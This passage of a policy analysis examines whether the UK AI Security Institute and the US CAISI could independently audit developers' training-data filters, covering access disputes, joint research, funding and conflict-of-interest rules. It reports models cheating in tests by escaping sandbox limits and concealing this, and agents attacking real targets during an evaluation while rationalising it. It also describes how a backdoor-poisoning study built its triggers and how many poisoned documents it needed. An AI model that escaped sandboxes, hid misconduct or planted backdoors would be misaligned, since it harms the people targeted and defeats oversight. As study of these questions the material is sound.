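The government decides what to publish about AISI's tests, and it takes the developers' commercial interests into account. The trade association techUK (2024) wrote in February 2024 that AISI's original policy was to publish selected parts of its results and withhold proprietary, sensitive or national security information. AISI would also keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests.

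In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models AISI tests or can access, because of commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). AISI aims to publish results where those sensitivities allow.

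This policy makes AISI's public record hard to interpret. Outsiders don't know how many tests AISI ran, which companies declined, or what it left out of its published results. They also don't know whether a developer can see a draft, ask for changes or block publication. These gaps may be tolerable for ordinary model testing, but a published filter audit that omitted the residue count for commercial reasons would be of little use, since nobody outside could repeat the count.

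After an adverse finding, AISI can recommend changes but can't require them. Ministers say this works well. In March 2026 Narayan said, in another answer on Parallel Parliament, that AISI's tests had found many vulnerabilities, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed before release. The two companies' own accounts suggest that this is accurate, but in those cases the company agreed with the finding. If a company disagreed and released the model anyway, AISI could take no further step, and the public might not hear about the disagreement.

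### What developers say about their filters

OpenAI made one of the clearest public claims to have filtered hazardous knowledge when it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. According to the model card, which describes the models' training and tests, OpenAI removed harmful data before training, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. It reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it had built for GPT-4o, an earlier model. OpenAI did not publish the filters, how much data they removed or an estimate of what they missed.

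OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous by training it further on biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might, and concluded that it stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. Three independent expert groups reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted many of their suggestions. But the groups reviewed an experiment on a finished model, and OpenAI did not describe them as having examined the filter or the training data. Anyone can download gpt-oss, so outsiders can repeat such experiments, but a low score on dangerous tasks would not show that the filter had worked.

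Anthropic has published more about how filtering works. In an August 2025 research post, its staff compared several classifiers for spotting text on mass-casualty weapons, filtered a corpus and pretrained experimental models on what remained. On a test of harmful knowledge, filtering cut the models' advantage over random guessing by a third, with little effect on other abilities. In the system card (its longer equivalent of a model card) for the commercial Claude 4 models, released that May, Anthropic said only that it had used several data cleaning and filtering methods, including classification. Readers can't tell whether the classifiers screened for weapons material, spam or poor writing.

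Google and Meta barely mentioned weapons when they described their filters. Google's model card for Gemma 3, an open-weight model released in March 2025, lists filters for child sexual abuse material and some personal data, along with filtering for quality and safety in line with company policies. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models describes removing websites with adult content, sites likely to hold a lot of personal information, and sites that ranked as harmful under Meta's safety standards. Both companies may have removed a great deal of hazardous biology under those headings, but neither claimed this in a form that anyone could check.

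OpenAI named the subject it filtered out of gpt-oss's training data and the filter it used, so an auditor could ask to rerun that filter and count what got through. With Gemma or Llama, the auditor would first have to get the company to state what it had tried to remove.

Deep Ignorance criticized developers in 2025 for mentioning filtering without giving precise details, and this still appears to be true. Anthropic's experiments come closest to an exception, along with later work on token-level filtering by Radford and Rathi, who works partly at Anthropic. Neither describes what Anthropic removed from the training data of a model it sells. No developer seems to have published, for a commercial model, the figures that Deep Ignorance gave for its own models, such as the share of documents removed and the classifier's threshold.

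There is no public record of AISI or any other safety institute auditing a training-data filter. An institute could have done so in confidence, and the government would not confirm it because it refuses to comment on individual models. But a confidential audit would not help customers, regulators or rival researchers decide whether to believe a developer's claim about its filtering.

### The interruption of September and October 2026

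A developer or the American government can also cut off the access AISI has. AISI has had trouble with access since its early days. According to Computer Weekly, a Commons committee was concerned in 2024 about reports that the institute could not get some models before release, although developers had agreed to this access at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023.

The American government first intervened on 12 June 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (RUSI, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*). Four days later, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was among the very few bodies Anthropic had allowed to examine the models before launch (transcript in Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If the order affected AISI at all, it did so only briefly, because AISI was running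 Mythos 5 in its own tests by late July.

On 1 September Anthropic released two more models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It limited Mythos 5.1, which it had designed for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to approved users. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to AISI, the first time a major model had bypassed the institute before launch, though comparable American organisations had received it. Anthropic's announcement said that only a set of US organisations could use the model for now, and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to partners abroad (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The company gave no further explanation.

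The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that a Cabinet Office spokesperson said AISI continued to collaborate closely with the company and had just tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release. At that point, Anthropic's decision could have been a single exception.

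On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House, through its Office of the National Cyber Director, had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, took the request to cover that week's launches. The stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the models went to partners. A senior official told Politico that the request was made "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, and both companies declined to comment (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

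The official's account seems to conflict with the test of GPT-6 Astra three weeks earlier. American testers may have already finished testing Astra, or the policy may have been newer and less uniform than the official suggested.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the change as a softer American stance on international AI safety work. The minister, Narayan, confirmed it on 12 October and credited close work with the United States. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that, when asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

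The usual figure of 17 days for the interruption is the time between newspaper reports of the request and of its withdrawal, but the White House may have made the request earlier. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, at least 40 days from its release to the withdrawal, and neither the minister nor the companies have said publicly whether AISI then received the model.

TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* collected differing early reactions to the episode. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, expected it to happen again because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years "unserious". Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, saw a "worrying precedent", partly because AISI has more overall capacity than its American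 counterpart. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth".

### Does dependence on goodwill soften findings?

As an auditor, AISI could face a self-interest threat. Suppose it had access to a developer's discarded documents and found that the filter had missed far more than the company claimed. If AISI reported this bluntly, it might lose early access to the company's next three models, and with it the chance to catch dangers in them. Even without any threat from the developer, a director who was neither timid nor corrupt could sincerely decide that the public would be better off with a gentler report and continued access.

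The events of autumn 2026 show how easily access can stop, but they are weak evidence that companies withdraw it as punishment. On 4 August AISI disclosed that agents running on Mythos 5 and on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had acted against real people and organisations during one of its tests, and four weeks later Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. The timing looks suspicious, but retaliation seems unlikely. OpenAI, whose model was also involved, still submitted GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations generally, and the White House later gave its own reason, which was unrelated to AISI's findings.

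If Washington decides who gets access, AISI gains less by being lenient with a developer, because a favourable report on Anthropic would not have swayed the Office of the National Cyber Director. But AISI might have reason not to embarrass the American government, for example with a harsh finding on a model that US testers had already passed. Under the accountants' code, this would probably count as an intimidation threat if officials pressured AISI, and as a self-interest threat if AISI only anticipated the pressure.

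AISI's defenders can reply that it publishes findings developers dislike. In July 2026 it reported on cheating, which it defined as taking a shortcut outside a task's scope or against its rules. The tests asked models to find a hidden "flag" in a computer system within set limits. Some searched the web for the answer, and others got round the limits of the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives rates over 475 runs for each model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated most often, in 14.1% of runs, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6% and GPT-5.5 at 11.4%. Anthropic's Claude 4.7 Opus cheated in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When asked afterwards, the models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time.

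Publishing that result took some courage, but it was bad for every company tested, so none had a particular reason to complain. A finding that is bad mainly for one developer is a better test of AISI's independence. AISI published one after the interruption, about the July 2026 incident it had already disclosed.

AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had been running a cyber evaluation with open internet access and some safety filters off. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and contained the problem within about an hour. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real targets. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that there were 19 such actions and that AISI identified no resulting real-world harm.

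AISI followed this with a study, dated 23 October, of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. Narayan had confirmed eleven days earlier that access was back. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies but described the problems as particularly prominent in Mythos 5. The study's timing and its criticism of Mythos 5 in particular suggest that AISI was not anxious to please Anthropic.

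AISI's reporting of the incident is also some evidence that it would not hide its own mistakes in an audit. The agents had escaped the limits of AISI's own test, so the institute was reporting a failure in its own setup as well as in the models, and it did so within a week. The evidence is limited because real people and organisations had been targets, and the story might well have come out anyway.

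This record shows that AISI is sometimes willing to publish findings that offend. It can't show how often AISI withholds findings, because outsiders can't see the unpublished ones and the government does not disclose how many tests there were.

The record also comes from work that developers have reason to welcome. When AISI finds a jailbreak, the company gets free expert help and can often fix the fault before release. A filter audit would offer the company much less. If auditors found after training that the data still held much of the material the filter was meant to catch, removing the knowledge properly would mean filtering again and repeating pretraining, the most expensive stage. The company could add other safeguards, but its public claim about filtering would still have been false. It would therefore have more reason to resent an adverse audit than an adverse model test, and an institute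 that depended on its goodwill would have more reason to hesitate before publishing the audit.

A legal right of access would reduce companies' leverage, and Narayan, who defends the voluntary system, has not ruled out legislation. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that companies based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. A British statute could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not compel Anthropic to defy an American order like the one of 12 June. A company caught between the two governments might leave the British market.

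## Joint research and shared funding with developers the institute tests

EleutherAI sells no product that AISI would need to oversee, so a close relationship between the two creates little conflict of interest. AISI also does joint research with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and OpenAI and Anthropic contribute to a research fund that it runs. AISI tests models from all three companies, and a filter audit would probably involve one of these companies.

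### Poisoned documents: the study with Anthropic

In October 2025, researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). In a poisoning attack, someone plants documents on the web in the hope that a developer will train a model on them. The documents can create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until someone types a trigger phrase and then does what the attacker wants. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker must control some percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be an implausible amount of text. The researchers tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

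The team trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model learned from 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens, to teach the model to answer the trigger with gibberish. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

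The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded with 250, regardless of model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The team measured success by the rise in perplexity, roughly how unpredictable text is, after the trigger. A rise of 50 already meant visibly damaged output, and the successful attacks produced rises of more than 200.

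Two smaller sets of experiments showed the same pattern. In one, the team continued training Pythia, an open model from EleutherAI, on documents that taught it to switch from English to German after the trigger. In the other, it fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to obey harmful requests when they came with a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data in the fine-tuning from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

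Producing gibberish is about the simplest thing a backdoor can do, and Anthropic acknowledges that the same rule may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. In the team's tests, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant removed the pretraining backdoors.

The study suggests that a filter auditor who samples documents at random would probably miss the poisoned ones. If all documents were about the same length, the 250 poisoned documents would be 1.6 in every million of the largest model's corpus, and an auditor who read 10,000 documents at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing one. Testing the model would probably not reveal them either, because the tester does not know the trigger.

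But the study tested a gibberish backdoor, which is one association repeated 250 times, whereas a model learns virology from many documents that each teach something different. The study therefore does not show how much hazardous material a filter can miss before a model learns something dangerous. The figure of 250 does not establish a tolerable limit or prove that any missed material makes the filter fail.

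Javier Rando of Anthropic, with advice from two colleagues there, designed and ran the main experiment, which trained models from scratch. Alexandra Souly of AISI did most of the work on Pythia and on fine-tuning. The Pythia models ran on a publicly funded supercomputer in Birmingham. Xander Davies and Robert Kirk of AISI led the project, though its best-known result depended on Anthropic's work. The team did not release code or data that might help an attacker, so outsiders who doubt the result would have to pay for their own training runs.

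The main threat to independence here is familiarity. Of the thirteen authors, four belonged to AISI, three to Anthropic and six to the Turing Institute. Three of the four from AISI (Davies, Kirk and Yarin Gal) had also worked on Deep Ignorance, so a fairly small group seems to hold AISI's knowledge of training data. The self-review threat is slight for now, because the study did not produce a filter. Souly and colleagues call for research on defences, including data filtering before training. If the same group later built a filter, AISI would have invented it jointly with a company it tests.

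The documented safeguards are the usual ones in science, mainly author affiliations and a statement of who did what. Anthropic's announcement does not mention whether the company could have delayed or stopped publication. The published result was awkward for every developer, so it does not show what would happen to a result that embarrassed only Anthropic.

Souly's later work is better evidence. A year after the poisoning study, Souly was second author of AISI's investigation of Anthropic's Mythos 5, which described the model's problems as particularly prominent. Joint work with Anthropic evidently did not stop Souly from criticising the company. An accountant would still ask why AISI assigned a recent collaborator of Anthropic to the investigation. The likely reason is that few people could do the work, which will also be true of filter audits.

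### The research memorandum with Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind had been submitting models to AISI since November 2023. In December 2025 the two signed a memorandum on joint research, alongside the broader one between the company and AISI's parent department. Isaac and Larter (2025), both of Google DeepMind, write in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that the company will share access to its proprietary models, data and ideas. The partners will also publish joint reports and hold technical discussions.

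Isaac and Larter list three subjects:

- Monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.
- The social and emotional effects of AI, including models that follow instructions correctly but still harm the user's wellbeing.
- The effect of AI on the economy, which the partners will study by simulating workplace tasks and having experts score them.

AISI's own shorter announcement leaves out the social and emotional effects.

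None of these subjects is data filtering, but the work on monitoring creates the same dual role. If AISI's researchers helped design a monitor that reads Gemini's reasoning, and Google DeepMind then cited the monitor as evidence that Gemini is safe, AISI's testers would have to judge how well their colleagues' monitor worked. They would also face a familiarity threat, and a self-interest threat if the company could withdraw the shared data after a harsh finding.

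Both sides promise joint publications, but neither explains in its announcement who decides what to publish. It is also unclear whether Google DeepMind may review drafts, or whether AISI may use what it learns as a research partner when it tests models. If an AISI researcher learned in confidence that a filter had missed a large category of documents, the institute might know that the company's public claim about the filter was false but be unable to report it.

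AISI describes the collaboration as "two-way", so it also plans to share ideas and data with the company. It presumably still withholds its test questions, though neither announcement mentions such a limit.

One safeguard is that AISI is not the only outsider testing Google DeepMind's models. The company also uses private firms such as Apollo Research, although it chooses those firms. The broader memorandum, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), protects shared data under privacy law and forbids the parties to process personal data without a separate agreement. These terms protect the public rather than AISI's independence. They would also complicate an audit, because a web corpus is full of names, addresses and private details, and AISI could not accept a copy of one under that memorandum alone.

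### Developers' money in the Alignment Project

AISI also takes money from developers to fund other people's research. Its Alignment Project is an international fund for work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. It opened in July 2025 with £15 million, a large sum for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of alignment work, had spent about $12 million on it in the previous year.

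By February 2026 the total had passed £27 million. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services had been backers from the start, and OpenAI and Microsoft had since joined. Other backers included charities, investors, British public funders and the Canadian and Australian safety institutes. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives no figure for any other company, so developers' combined share was at least that and could have been much larger.

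The first round attracted more than 800 applications, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The choice passed through several hands:

1. Research sponsors from AISI reviewed the short initial applications. From this stage on, AISI took conflicts of interest into account.
2. Each shortlisted applicant spent a few weeks improving the full proposal with a sponsor's help.
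3. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the finished proposals.
4. A selection board made the final decisions.

The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that sponsors stayed off the panel to avoid "advocacy bias". AISI thus accepted that someone who spent a few weeks improving a grant proposal could be biased in judging it. By that standard, someone who had spent a year developing a filter should not judge a company's use of it. However, the rule applied only to individuals, so AISI itself still both helped improve proposals and judged them.

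It is harder to establish how much developers influenced the choice of proposals. OpenAI stated in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not influence the selection process and only allowed the fund to support more proposals that experts had already vetted. That is plausible, since OpenAI joined late in the round. But under the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each funder could "review and score applications according to their own criteria". Anthropic, a funder throughout, had that option. The guidance does not specify how much weight such scores carried, and AISI's announcement of the winners does not indicate whether any funder gave them.

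Some members of the advisory board that guides the fund's direction have ties to AI developers or grant recipients. Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, sat on OpenAI's board when the fund opened. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the 60 grants. Advisers have no part in choosing grants under the published procedure, so there is no reason to think that Bengio influenced the award, but AISI did not explain in its announcement how it handled the connection. LawZero's project is also fairly close to data curation, because part of it tracks where web text comes from and how far a model should trust it.

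The money creates a self-interest threat. If AISI published a damning audit of OpenAI's filter, OpenAI could decline to contribute again. The threat is weaker than for an accountant who depends on a client's fees, because the grants go to outside researchers and the Treasury pays for AISI's own work. A charity, Renaissance Philanthropy, also helps to administer OpenAI's grant. AISI also has less reason to seek donors for now. It had planned a second round for summer 2026, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme as unlikely this year.

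Grant holders may be more exposed than AISI to funders' restrictions on publication. The fund sets these case by case, depending on who is paying, and AISI advised applicants to check a funder's requirements before releasing results. A researcher who used OpenAI's money to find a fault in an OpenAI model might have to ask the company before publishing, though a government grant would probably carry no such condition.

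### Staff movement and the rules on interests

People also move between AISI and the companies. The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its vice-chair, Jade Leung, both used to work at OpenAI, and Irving had also worked at Google DeepMind. Former employees create a familiarity threat. They may also still own shares in a developer, which would be a clear self-interest threat, and the public cannot see whether any do.

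As civil servants, AISI's staff must declare private interests that could conflict with their work, and managers can then move them off a task. The Business Appointment Rules apply for up to two years after they leave. Under these rules, the government can make them wait before taking a new job, or forbid them to lobby former colleagues or use privileged information.

UK officials have applied such rules to two people who joined Anthropic after leaving Downing Street. Government advice on Liam Booth-Smith, a former chief of staff there, relied on the eleven months since he had left and on the Cabinet Office's view that he held no particularly sensitive information. The committee that reviewed the appointment of Rishi Sunak, whose government founded AISI, was more worried. Although he had been out of office for fourteen months, its advice, published by the UK government, accepted a "reasonable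 concern" that people could see the appointment as offering Anthropic unfair access and influence.

A waiting period works because information goes out of date, so it would only partly work for someone who had audited a filter. Details of an unreleased model lose their value within months, but a former auditor who knew how AISI draws its samples could help a new employer prepare for audits long after that.

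### The ARIA dispute

In 2026 the same government faced a sharper version of this problem at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious scientific research and does not test AI models. ARIA's only direct connection with AISI here is that it, like Anthropic, backs the Alignment Project. Its chair, Matt Clifford, had also been the Prime Minister's AI adviser. UK government transparency records show that in that post he agreed to declare any interest that might conflict, or appear to conflict, with his public duties.

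On 31 July, officials learned that Clifford intended to join Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA. They judged that they could manage the conflict, and in August agreed that Clifford would withdraw from decisions that might benefit Anthropic. The public heard about the job on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest" in the committee's letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Anthropic's position was that a job engaging with governments would not conflict with the work at ARIA, according to Figueiredo's *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role* (2026). Clifford resigned on 6 September but agreed to stay until 6 November while ministers looked for a successor.

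The science minister's account, McDonald (2026), sets out stricter terms for those two months. ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on its use of the safeguards. Clifford could not let the post serve Anthropic's fundraising or public profile. McDonald also asked officials to consider stronger procedures for conflicts of interest across the new department.

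Onwurah had asked whether a conflict could ever be too serious for recusal. McDonald did not answer directly, but the episode suggests that it can. ARIA already had detailed rules for its programme directors. A director with a conflict must stand aside and, under the selection process in ARIA (2024), cannot even see the proposals concerned. This works because the proposals go to another director, but an agency has only one chair. Much of ARIA's research involves AI, so Clifford would have had to keep withdrawing from important business.

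AISI could easily recuse one researcher from a filter audit, but it would be hard to recuse everyone with the relevant expertise. About fifteen of its people, out of more than 100 technical staff, worked on the two filtering studies and the poisoning study. It could keep all fifteen off the audit, but the audit would then probably lack most of the staff who have trained a model from scratch or tried to defeat a filter. AISI's directors would still approve the report, and they have no obvious replacements.

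ARIA's case also shows how much depends on publicity. Officials had known about Clifford's plans for five weeks and considered recusal sufficient, but Clifford resigned four days after the news came out. The recusal terms became public because a parliamentary committee asked for them. MPs have not yet had a comparable reason to ask who at AISI must recuse themselves, and from what.

### What the ties give AISI

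Ministers regard close collaboration with industry as the point of the institute. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued in an answer republished by Parallel Parliament that it allows the two sides to share information and reduce risks. The argument has some force, because only a few organisations can train models at the leading edge, and people who have never seen it done may not know which records a training run produces or which exemptions an engineer would quietly allow. OpenAI makes a related point that some research depends on access to advanced models and large amounts of computing, which outsiders seldom have.

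Joint work may also make a developer more willing to share sensitive data. After a year of working with AISI's researchers, a company knows how they handle secrets, and it might show them documents it filtered out of its training data that it would refuse to show a stranger.

So far, however, close ties have mostly helped with testing finished models. The poisoning study used experimental models, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that AISI saw Claude's training data. AISI learned much of what it knows about filters from its work with EleutherAI, which involved no developer that it tests. An institute can learn how to build and attack a filter through that kind of partnership, with much less harm to its independence, but it cannot learn how a particular company stores, screens and logs trillions of tokens. The company's own engineers are best placed to explain that.

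## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also does joint research with developers and tests their models. It writes official guidance on making models safer, which lists filtering training data as one measure developers can take. If CAISI audited a filter, it might be assessing a company that had followed CAISI's advice.

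### A testing office inside a standards agency

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Companies are mostly free to ignore what NIST publishes, and the agency generally can't compel them to hand over models or documents. The Biden administration set up the centre as the US AI Safety Institute, to develop tests and guidelines for AI, after a 2023 executive order.

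Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) its name and a new mission on 3 June 2025. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI is industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. It writes voluntary guidelines, signs voluntary agreements with developers, and evaluates risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Lutnick also told it to assess the AI systems of "adversaries", guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

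Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece, called the renaming a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. The mission statement largely supports this reading, although biological and chemical weapons, the main reason to filter training data, stayed on CAISI's list. In the accountants' terms, the new mission creates an advocacy threat, because an auditor that must also promote an industry has a reason to hope the industry's safety claims are true.

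CAISI is also small and has had unstable leadership. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget (Associated Press, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). By November the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because the administration prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI". Almost all of the centre's work so far predates that change.

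### The agreements and their legal form

The centre signed its first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. They are memoranda of understanding, like the British ones, but NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes firmer terms on access. Each sets up a framework for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after release. Each also provides for joint research on evaluating risks and on "methods to mitigate those risks", so it covers both developing and testing safeguards.

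Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not specify the legal form of the new agreements. It said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, and that developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies can take part in the evaluations.

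The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) presented as a main feature of the deal. Classified facilities would be a suitable place for filter auditors to read documents that were removed for being useful to weapon-makers. But NIST's announcement concerns access to models and does not mention training data.

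CAISI sometimes uses a more formal arrangement, the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which Congress created in 1986 so that companies could work with federal laboratories. Both sides can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but only the partner can contribute money. The laboratory must keep the partner's trade secrets confidential, and it can shield commercially sensitive results of the joint work from freedom-of-information requests for up to five years. NIST used a CRADA for the AI research consortium it launched in 2024, whose first members included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta.

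These terms make sense when two parties are inventing something together, because a company is unlikely to share secrets that a competitor could then request. They suit audits poorly because the company may regard an adverse finding as commercially sensitive. Research partners also help plan the work, which is a problem in an audit because the company being audited should not choose the samples.

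No public evidence shows that the testing agreements are CRADAs, and the first two were not. But a memorandum that combines research with testing raises a similar problem, because the company is a partner in both. The two activities can mix closely, as they did in CAISI's 2025 work with OpenAI and Anthropic, carried out with AISI. NIST credited "CAISI's research and evaluations" with concrete security improvements at both companies. If CAISI helped a company redesign a safeguard and then tested the next model, it would be testing its own suggestions.

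### What the guidance says about filtering

CAISI inherited NIST AI 800-1, a set of draft guidelines on the misuse of powerful AI models. The U.S. AI Safety Institute published the second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), in January of that year. NIST asked for comments by 15 March in its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), and no final version seems to have followed.

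Filtering comes first in the draft's table of example mitigations. The institute suggests removing training examples, such as biological sequence data, that could give a model capabilities that make misuse more likely. An appendix on chemical and biological risks adds that filtering out material such as "viral and toxin data" may reduce some risks while preserving useful abilities. It also lists three limitations: a model may generalise from other areas of biology to an agent absent from its training data, someone who steals the model can train it on the missing data, and filtering may hinder legitimate researchers. The British-led study of protein models later showed that further training on viral data can restore what a filter removed, and that this takes few resources.

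The institute's draft did not explain how to check a filter. It told developers to gather evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it, for example by having a red team try to misuse the model. This would test the finished model but not the training data, and the draft's warning about generalisation implies that a model could know about a toxin even if the filter missed no documents about it.

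The draft recommends two practices that would help an auditor. Developers should share their criteria for filtering data "when possible"; outsiders would then at least know what a filter was meant to catch. Developers should also measure how much their training data overlaps with their test questions, since a model that has seen the answers will score too well. Searching a corpus for test questions is technically similar to searching it for hazardous documents, so a developer that followed this advice would already have some of the tools for a filter audit.

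### Testing against one's own guidance

CAISI's self-review threat differs from AISI's. AISI's researchers published experiments with a particular filter and recommended the method to developers. CAISI's predecessor wrote a few cautious sentences about filtering in general and left each company to choose its own keyword list, classifier and threshold. A CAISI auditor who found a lot of residue would mostly be criticising the company's choices. CAISI's predecessor had also warned about the method's weaknesses, so a poor result would not embarrass it much.

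Many government bodies, including nuclear regulators, both write rules and inspect companies for compliance. This causes little trouble when the inspector only has to decide whether a company followed a rule, but more when the rule itself may be flawed.

Suppose a developer publicly says, in the draft's words, that it removed viral and toxin data. CAISI audits the filter and finds that it deleted genetic sequences and virology papers but kept thousands of forum posts about growing and drying bacteria. The developer has done what it said and what the guidance suggested. An outside auditor could more easily report that the filter missed the more useful material, because CAISI would have to admit that its own examples had pointed developers at the wrong documents.

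The change of government in 2025 probably weakened this threat, because officials under Lutnick have no obvious reason to defend a Biden administration document. The threat could return if CAISI issued a final version under its own name, particularly if companies cited the guidance as proof that their filters were adequate.

### Checking data that stays private

CAISI has not, as far as is publicly known, issued a method for checking a training-data filter. The nearest thing is a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for analysing data without its owner handing it over. According to NIST's *Announcement* (27 March 2026), the partners will use OpenMined's PySyft software to study how to evaluate AI systems when the data, the models or the test questions must remain confidential.

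This kind of software lets an outside researcher run a calculation where the data is stored and receive only the result the owner approves. In a filter audit, CAISI could run its own classifier on a developer's servers, over the filtered corpus, and receive a count of suspicious documents without the developer having to release trillions of words or CAISI having to publish its classifier.

This would remove one of the main practical objections to an audit. The auditors would still need to read some flagged documents, because classifiers make many mistakes. They would also need proof that the corpus on the server was the one the model was trained on, which requires the fingerprints and logs described earlier. NIST's announcement does not mention training data filters. The applications it gives are measurements, such as how much AI raises workers' productivity.

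OpenMined, like EleutherAI, makes no models that the government needs to assess, so this partnership creates no familiarity threat at the companies CAISI would later audit.

### Judging Chinese rivals

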